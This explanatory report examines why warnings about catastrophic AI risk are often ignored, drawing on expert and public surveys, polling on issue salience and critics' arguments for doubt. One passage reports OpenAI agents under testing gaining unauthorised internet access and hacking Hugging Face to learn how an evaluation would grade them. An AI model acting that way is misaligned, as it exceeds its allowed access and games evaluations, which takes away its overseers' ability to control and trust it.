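# Why warnings about AI risk are often ignored

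## The warnings and what it means to ignore them

Since the 1950s, scientists have raised the possibility that machines able to learn and reason could escape human control. From 2023, many people who build such machines publicly said the same, including the heads of leading AI companies, senior researchers and former employees who had resigned in alarm. Some spoke of human extinction. Most of what they asked for has not happened. Companies kept building more capable systems, without the pauses and bans that some of those giving the warnings wanted.

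By late 2026 most Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them, and governments had begun to respond. So people may not have ignored the warnings, or only some people may have ignored some of them. Some who did not act may also have considered a warning and found the evidence for it weak, in which case their inaction needs no further explanation.

In this report, a warning is a public statement that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, intended to change what people, firms or governments do. The warnings covered here concern catastrophic risk, which is the chance of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction.

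Advanced AI covers today's general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that developers hope to build next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose systems as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The stronger systems are called either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual work, or superintelligence, which means AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every field. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable models of its time.

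Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Its usual cause is misalignment, in which a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that show only once the system has more freedom to act. The other main worry is misuse, in which a system does harm by following someone's instructions. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running* (2026) gives the example of criminals who use AI to create and spread a deadly disease.

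### The main warnings

In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler played with the idea that machines might one day take control of humanity, and both of the mathematicians who first raised the matter for computers referred to him. The earlier of the two, Alan Turing, concluded in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Mocking AI Panic* recounts that he thought the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and likely within the next thousand years if it came at all. It is doubtful whether this was a warning, since Turing asked nothing of his listeners, and the Cambridge scholar Bernardo Gonçalves argues that he imagined his learning machines in a "utopian frame of mind", expecting them to help distribute power.

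Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), clearly meant to warn people. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes checkers programs that learned from their own games. After ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it, and its designer no longer foresaw what it would do. Because machines also act faster than people, Wiener argued, people may understand what a machine is doing only when it is too late to intervene. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Since nobody can count on stopping such a machine in time, he concluded, people had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one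 they really want. He complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the danger because they assumed a machine could produce only what people had put into it.

In 1965, I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Many later warnings rest on this idea, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) traces it from Good to recent forecasts. The idea remained a specialist interest for decades, until a 2014 article in *The Huffington Post* by the physicist Stephen Hawking with Frank Wilczek, Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell brought it to a much larger audience. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that AI's effect would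 depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the requests became more specific. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that others could verify. Two months later, a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well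 as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement proposed no measures, and its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), described its purpose as to "open up discussion".

In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, made a narrower request, asking the companies to drop terms that forbade criticism about risk. They wrote in a letter, reported by The Hill, that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. The largest request came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support.

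The warnings of 2026 came mostly from inside the AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote three of them. In January he argued for starting with transparency legislation, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In June he published another essay, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside it. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a joint letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as asking for government help to build the means to slow AI development, should that become necessary. In September Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned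 from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

### What each request would cost

These people asked for very different things, and some requests were much harder to grant than others. Agreeing to take more care, or to treat extinction as a priority, is easy because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular action. Altman and Hassabis could sign the 2023 statement while running two of the companies it concerned.

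Public budgets or donors usually pay for more research, and no company has to stop what it is doing. Testing and disclosure are a greater burden on developers, who must give up staff time and some secrecy, and a bad result can delay a product. In a slowdown they lose revenue, and also their position in the market if competitors carry on. A ban on superintelligence would take away the product that several of them exist to build.

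The July 2026 letter falls between disclosure and a slowdown, since the signatories wanted the tools for slowing down but left open whether anyone should use them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down or on how bad things might get. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, found the same wording too soft. Even with the soft wording, about 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, though the share was larger among senior people. A modest request attracts more names, but a government can also grant it without changing much.

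A hearer can also grant only part of a request. Amodei's September plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed immediately to the first, giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. He left limits on the pace of development to the second and third steps, which needed agreement among companies and then among governments. Similarly, a government that pays for safety research but refuses a pause has acted on one warning and rejected another. Describing both cases as "ignored" warnings hides how much each hearer was willing to give up.

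### Four steps, and four ways to fail

A warning works only if people hear it, believe it, give it enough priority over other problems, and act on it. It can fail at any of these steps, so "ignored" can mean four different things, and evidence that a warning failed at one step often doesn't show that it failed at another.

| Step | What "ignored" means if the warning fails here | Evidence that tests it |
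|---|---|---|
| Heard | Unheard: the people who matter do not know of it | News coverage, audience figures, surveys of what people have heard |
| Believed | Disbelieved: they know of it and doubt it | Surveys of how likely people think the harm is; experiments comparing people who read a warning with people who did not |
| Ranked | Ranked low: they believe it and put other problems first | Polls that ask for the most important problem; votes, budgets and the time legislators spend |
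| Acted on | Accepted without action: they call it urgent and leave things as they are | Laws, spending and company conduct, set against what the warners requested |

The first meaning is the easiest to check and the least likely to apply to the recent warnings. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), though that figure shows little about how many people took them in. The evidence is stronger for officials, who can hardly have missed the warnings. Governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 to discuss the safety of advanced AI, and they requested the report by Bengio and colleagues.

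To judge whether people are wrong to doubt the warnings, we have to look at their reasons and how well those reasons have held up, because a survey can only measure the doubt. The Brookings commentary of July 2025 approved, for the time being, of policymakers who set extinction aside as speculative, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Within a year, as Nolan notes, Anthropic reported that its models were writing most of the code that went into its own codebase. That reason has held up poorly, but it does not follow that the danger is as large as the warners think. Some of them acknowledge that they could be wrong, including Amodei, who allowed in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that his concerns could turn out to be moot.

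An official can also take a warning seriously and still decide, rightly or wrongly, to wait for more evidence. Officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

The third step depends on salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they want dealt with, not how worried they say they are. A person can tell a pollster that AI is frightening and then vote based on the cost of living. In practice, ranking and belief are hard to separate. The Brookings commentary argued both that the danger was remote and that more urgent harms from AI should be funded first, and either view alone would have been enough reason to rank extinction lower.

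Two ideas from economics matter at the last step. An externality is a harm from an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. If a company's model causes a disaster, most of the victims will be people outside the company, so its managers may believe in the risk and still give it too little weight. A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The signatories of the July 2026 letter described their own position in nearly these terms, writing that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", as AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reported. These people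 have a view to press, but their testimony is some evidence against the idea that everyone inside the companies disbelieves the warnings.

People can accept a warning but reject the proposed remedy, which complicates the fourth meaning. Amodei took the risk seriously, but in retrospect he says the 2023 call for a pause "made little sense" at the time. He argues that the models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He also ran a company that would have lost money from a pause, and it is hard for outsiders to know how much each consideration influenced him.

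## What experts and the public believe, and how the public ranks AI

Most of the evidence on the second and third steps, belief and ranking, comes from surveys. Experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk, but they seem more divided than they are because pollsters have asked different kinds of experts different questions. Large majorities of Americans say that AI worries them and that they want safety rules for it, but hardly any name it when asked for the country's most important problem.

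### What experts expect

AI Impacts, a research organisation focused on existential risk, ran a widely quoted survey in 2023. It recruited 2,778 researchers through their contributions to major AI conferences and journals. One question was about the probability of future AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

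The gap between the median of 5 per cent and the mean of 16.2 per cent shows how little the researchers agreed. The median is the middle answer, so half of them said 5 per cent or less, and the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent. A journalist could accurately write either that the typical researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster or that researchers on average see a chance of about one in six.

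It is also hard to know which disaster the researchers had in mind. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, which people might survive, and it sets no deadline. A researcher who finds extinction far-fetched but can imagine people someday losing control of their future has good reason to give a high answer.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that the resulting numbers hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. The objection has some merit, since it is hard to see what method would lead anyone to 5 per cent instead of 2 or 10. Still, at least half of those who answered said 5 per cent or more, which people who thought the danger imaginary would not have said.

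The Forecasting Research Institute asked about events that are easier to recognise if they happen. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and the institute also surveys the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come by 2035 as later. They most often expected it to begin with a cyberattack or with errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

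An event of that size could be no deadlier than a single plane crash, and it falls far short of what most of the warnings describe. The institute also asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Here the experts gave much lower odds, which depended on how fast they were told to assume AI would improve. These are the median experts' answers:

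| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. A writer can therefore cite the same report for the panel's estimate of a 62 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent chance of an AI disaster by 2050, depending on the size of the disaster and the speed of progress.

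Some panellists doubted that the death toll would ever reach a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to adopt protective rules first. Their forecasts of harm therefore depend partly on governments responding in time, so it is a mistake to cite them as a reason for governments to do nothing.

Even a 1 per cent chance of losing a tenth of the world's roughly eight billion people amounts to about eight million expected deaths. The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the share was roughly 30 per cent. Some experts gave AI a large share because they could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which it played no part, so a high figure may include disasters that other people would blame on war or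 disease.

### The survey that found few researchers worried about extinction

A University College London survey seems at first to contradict this. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers and asked, among many other questions, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not" and calls the result a corrective to media hype.

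The question doesn't support a claim that strong. Researchers could name only one worry, so their answers show how they rank the dangers of AI, and someone can rank a danger low while still believing it is real. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, the median in the AI Impacts survey, might well have answered "misinformation", which is already happening. Both surveys could be accurate even if the same people had answered them.

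The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and for disempowerment (1.0 per cent), which AI Impacts had treated as comparable to extinction. The three categories total at most 8.4 per cent, because the team could put one answer in several categories. By that count, worry about losing control of AI was about as common as worry about misinformation. That is still a small minority, and the researchers' main finding that no single fear dominated still holds.

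The survey's response rate was only 7.6 per cent, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. About 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so relatively few came from the companies whose staff gave most of the 2026 warnings. The answers also date from the summer of 2024, when AI agents could do far less than they can now, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

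### Why experts differ

Much of the disagreement seems to come from what people expect AI to be able to do. In the London survey, 51 per cent agreed AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. About 5 per cent of those who thought it inevitable gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1 per cent of those who did not. Those who did not were five times as likely as those who did to worry about hype. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who believes this has little reason to fear today's methods, even if they think AGI would be very dangerous.

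Survey results also depend on who is asked. People who think the danger is large are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so safety researchers would probably give high estimates whatever the true risk. But they have also spent more time on the question than most AI researchers, many of whom work on unrelated problems such as recognising objects in images. Leaving safety researchers out would bias the result downwards.

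Many AI scientists think the technology carries both high risks and high benefits. In a survey of 2,352 of them by Luye Bao and colleagues, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, this was the most common view, held by 41 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the public shared it. Holding this view helps to explain how the head of an AI company can sign a statement about extinction and keep building AI, though such a person also has an interest in holding it.

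Claims about what "experts believe" therefore need more detail. The surveys do show that researchers as a group regard catastrophe as neither likely nor absurd. An official could use these numbers to justify either acting or waiting.

### What the public believes

In late September 2026, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Twenty-five per cent had little or no concern. Earlier that month, CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

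These results are strong evidence against the claim that the warnings are ignored, if "ignored" means that the public has not heard them or thinks them ridiculous. But people can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely. Quinnipiac described a threat that AI "could potentially" pose, and a person who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can sincerely call it concerning.

Members of the public surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 35 per cent chance to the event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, while experts gave it 62 per cent. Oddly, many people who worry about the end of humanity apparently think a far smaller disaster will probably not happen. This may be because the institute surveyed different people from Quinnipiac, some months earlier. People may also report worry as a feeling and only work out a probability when asked for one. Either way,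 the 73 per cent does not measure the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

People also worry about different kinds of catastrophe. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. Both are catastrophic risks, but they call for different precautions. Someone who mainly fears criminals or hostile governments may want developers to keep tight control of their models, and may not see why developers should slow down.

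The public is gloomier about AI in general than researchers are. In the London survey, 9 per cent of AI researchers thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, while an official survey in 2023 found that 28 per cent of people in the United Kingdom thought so. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely, because the researchers came from 92 countries. It still suggests that the public's unease has sources other than experts' warnings, since most experts are fairly positive about AI overall.

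### Support for action, and what it costs to express it

Most Americans also favour at least some of what the people warning about AI have asked for. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. More than three-quarters wanted something stronger than disclosure, with 47 per cent wanting companies to slow down and another 30 per cent wanting them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The second option is close to what the Future of Life Institute has been requesting since 2023.

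The 86 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret, because the drawback mentioned in the question, slower development, is one that many respondents would regard as a benefit. In a separate poll of 2,140 adults in the same week, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A harder test would ask people to choose between safety and something they want, such as cheaper medical care or a lead over China.

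The second poll, by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, came a little closer to such a test by asking people to rate several aims for government policy on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents did not have to give up one aim to get another, but they evidently did distinguish between them.

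Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on control and on workers. They differed more on speed, but most in both parties said AI was moving too quickly (76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans). The parties are much further apart on many other subjects.

People have little trust in the company leaders and politicians who might act on these wishes. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 24 per cent had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 per cent had none. Labow reports that 31 per cent approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. Several of the best-known warnings about AI come from company leaders. Since 73 per cent are concerned despite the distrust of those leaders, it seems likely that many people accept that AI is dangerous and count the companies among the reasons, rather than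 dismissing the warnings as salesmanship.

Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose answers show how one person can hold these opinions at once. He brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everyone, and said that people relate to it. But his greatest concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he did not think he could do anything to control where the technology went. A pollster could truthfully record him as worried about AI, but nothing he said suggests that he would vote on the risk of extinction.

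### How one poll can find 1 per cent and another 35

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the "most important problem facing this country today", as quoted by FOX 13 News in *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*. People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. In September 2026, 1 per cent gave an answer that Gallup placed under the advancement of computers and technology.

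In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 35 per cent included AI. Gallup also asked registered voters how important certain issues were to their vote for Congress, including the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Earlier in the year, Punchbowl News had asked senior congressional staff to guess which three issues would matter most to voters (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

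| Who asked, in 2026 | How people answered | AI or technology | Other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | In their own words | 1% | Healthcare, about 3% |
| AP-NORC, October, in EconoTimes | Could choose several issues | 35% | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, healthcare 69%, Iran war 64% |
| Gallup, October, in EconoTimes | Rated each issue; share saying "extremely important" | 30% (data centres only) | Iran 47% |
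| Punchbowl News, April | Staff guessed voters' top three | 6% (AI and data centres) | Inflation and cost of living 93% |

The first two rows of the table can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Gallup's result includes only people who thought of AI unprompted, when they were probably thinking about their bills or the news. A list reminds people of AI, so someone who would never have thought of it can still sincerely decide that it matters to them.

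People who can choose several issues also don't have to drop another issue to choose AI. The five AP-NORC percentages in the table add up to 337, so the average respondent chose more than three of those issues. Gallup also counts more than one answer if people offer them, but its totals for the first seven months of the year were between 133 and 140 per cent (Gallup, 2026), so people typically gave one problem and sometimes two. AI therefore competes with other issues much more in Gallup's question, where mentioning it usually means leaving out inflation or the government.

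Other issues show the same gap. Healthcare gets about 3 per cent in Gallup's question and 69 per cent in AP-NORC's, and the lower figure doesn't mean that Americans don't care about it. Even the top answers to an open question usually get modest shares. In February, government and poor leadership came first with 29 per cent. When Gallup asked a similar question in 107 countries, the most common answer was economic troubles, named by a median of 23 per cent, as Semafor reports in *Economic worries top list of world’s concerns, report finds* (2026). A result of 1 per cent is low even by that standard, but it should be compared with the 29 per cent that the top answer got rather than with 100 per cent.

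Gallup's wording also makes people less likely to name catastrophic risk, because the question is about a problem facing the country *today*. Someone who believes that AI could kill millions of people in the 2030s, but who cannot afford this month's rent, could correctly answer "the cost of living". The categories may hide some concern as well, since a person who says "unemployment" while thinking of AI would presumably not be counted under technology. Governments can still act on problems that rank low in this poll. They have been passing environmental laws for decades, although the environment, including climate change, also stood at about 1 per cent for most of the year.

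The 35 per cent figure should be interpreted as carefully as the 1 per cent. It counts everyone for whom AI in general was an important issue, including people thinking about jobs, schools or electricity prices, and possibly some who want AI to develop faster. The share of voters who had the risk of catastrophe in mind must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Some AI issues, such as data centres, move voters for reasons other than the risk of losing control of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 per cent opposed building an AI data centre in their community. One of the university's business professors, quoted by EconoTimes, said that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". A candidate can win votes by opposing a local data centre without mentioning loss of control.

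By any of these measures, AI came well behind the leading issues in the November elections. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, ranks the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' top priorities. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) on election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Only about three in ten chose any other issue, so AI was the main concern of at most a minority, and probably a small one.

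The staff Punchbowl News questioned in April had expected something like this. Only 6 per cent of them put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues, with almost no difference between the parties. Their guess matters even if it was wrong, because politicians respond to the pressure they expect from voters. The staff may have underestimated how much voters care about the issue, but the 35 per cent in AP-NORC's poll cannot show that they did, since voters there could choose more than three issues.

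This evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion about the third step. Most Americans who are worried about AI put other problems first, and very few have AI uppermost in their minds. The polls don't show that these people are indifferent or that they would object if a government acted. They also don't show whether these people have judged AI less urgent than their other problems or simply haven't been thinking about it. Only in the second case would reminding them about AI easily change how they rank it.

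### Before and after September 2026

The September warnings were unusually prominent, but polls from before and after them found similar shares of Americans saying AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 per cent in February, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in late September. A May poll by the Economist and YouGov found a higher share, 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

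Those numbers are not good evidence of a rise and fall, because the pollsters offered different choices. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 16 per cent said they were not sure. Without them, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly would have been 75 per cent, well above AP-NORC's result in September. Such differences in method are large enough to hide a real change of several points in either direction, though a very large change would probably have shown up anyway.

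Comparing polls by the same pollster is safer than comparing polls by different ones. In September, 53 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 per cent expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed since March, but opinion had already been getting worse by then. In its March release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac reported that people were using AI more and liking it less, and that seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

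The clearest change also concerns work. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Gallup published this in mid-September, so most of the change came before that month's warnings. People can picture this harm happening to themselves, and warnings about extinction did not obviously contribute to the rise.

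The warnings may still have had an effect. Quinnipiac asked about harm and good in daily life, and a person could become more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about whether AI is useful at work. To detect that, a pollster would need to have asked the same people about human survival before and after September. Even then, other news in the same weeks could have changed their answers, so researchers also run experiments that show a warning to some people and not to others.

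Salience shows no clear change either. In answer to Gallup's open question, 1 per cent of people named technology both in August, before the September warnings, and in September, though people interviewed that month may have had little time to take the warnings in. The share had been below half a per cent from May to July, so it could be starting to rise, but the numbers are too small to tell. In a poll of a thousand people, 1 per cent is ten people, and Gallup had also recorded 1 per cent in April.

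## Reasons given for doubting the warnings

A minority of Americans have little or no concern about AI threatening human survival, and many AI researchers think such a catastrophe is very unlikely. If their reasons are good, their inaction needs no psychological or political explanation. Critics usually give one or more of four reasons: the evidence is speculative, talk of extinction distracts from present harms, the people giving the warnings profit from them, and earlier alarms about technology were often wrong. The first reason matters most, because AI could still be dangerous even if the other three were all true.

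### Speculative evidence and ordinary safeguards

The most developed case for doubt is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, as they have with other powerful technologies, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

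Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, because developers have to turn new methods into products, and people and firms then have to learn to use the products and often reorganise their work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before they gained much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. If they are right, governments will have time to notice problems and correct them.

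Narayanan and Kapoor use similar reasoning about misalignment. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much power, because it would already have failed easier tests. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question.

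Some skeptics also distrust any estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the odds of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model for AI. These skeptics prefer that governments adopt measures that help whether or not the danger is real, such as research on risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, which they think would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same weaknesses. They have considered the warnings and accept some of what the people giving them ask for.

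The asteroid comparison somewhat weakens the doubters' case, because astronomers who could not rule out an impact kept watching the asteroid closely. Measuring an asteroid is also safe, whereas people may only find out how a very capable AI behaves by building one. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project forecasters who expect much faster change, rejects the idea that a risk deserves less priority because it is speculative.

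Events in 2026 undermined part of the case for doubting the warnings. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Then hundreds of OpenAI agents that were still being tested got onto the internet, though nobody had decided to give them access, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation would grade them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cybersecurity.

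Kapoor and Narayanan kept the rest of their argument. They wrote that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They take this as support for their view that dangers appear gradually. This is a fair reading of the known cases, but those cases would not include an agent that hid its traces well.

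The year's gains in capability are harder to interpret. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes one week in November in which an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture five hours apart. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should count as evidence for or against their view, because they expect slow effects even from fast-improving AI. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Vinsel still found people taking up AI in "the most normal way imaginable" that month. But as *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) points out, slow effects at first do not guarantee slow effects later. Slow adoption also offers little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker does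 not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026).

Both sides agree that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people directing the work, would matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs. Some of the process has already begun. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration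 to help from AI. In an online note, Narayanan replies that people still do the work that is hard to specify as a task, which limits the speed and keeps them in control. He thinks regulators should focus on the point at which people no longer do that work.

### Attention to present harms

Some critics say that warnings about existential threats draw attention away from harms such as misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Blake Richards and colleagues made the same complaint in *Noema* in 2023. Some critics, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, think the diversion is deliberate. Gebru has pointed out that some of the people giving the warnings also invest heavily in AI companies.

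*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates these complaints as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. The second is that these effects distract people from the harms AI causes today.

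They find little evidence for either premise. The success of ChatGPT explains the surge in investment better than talk of extinction does. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread, and in later experiments, reading about extinction did not make people less worried about present harms. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has organised several of the warnings, but Newsom's decisions on the bills are public record.

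Such evidence cannot show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, regulators who spend their time removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

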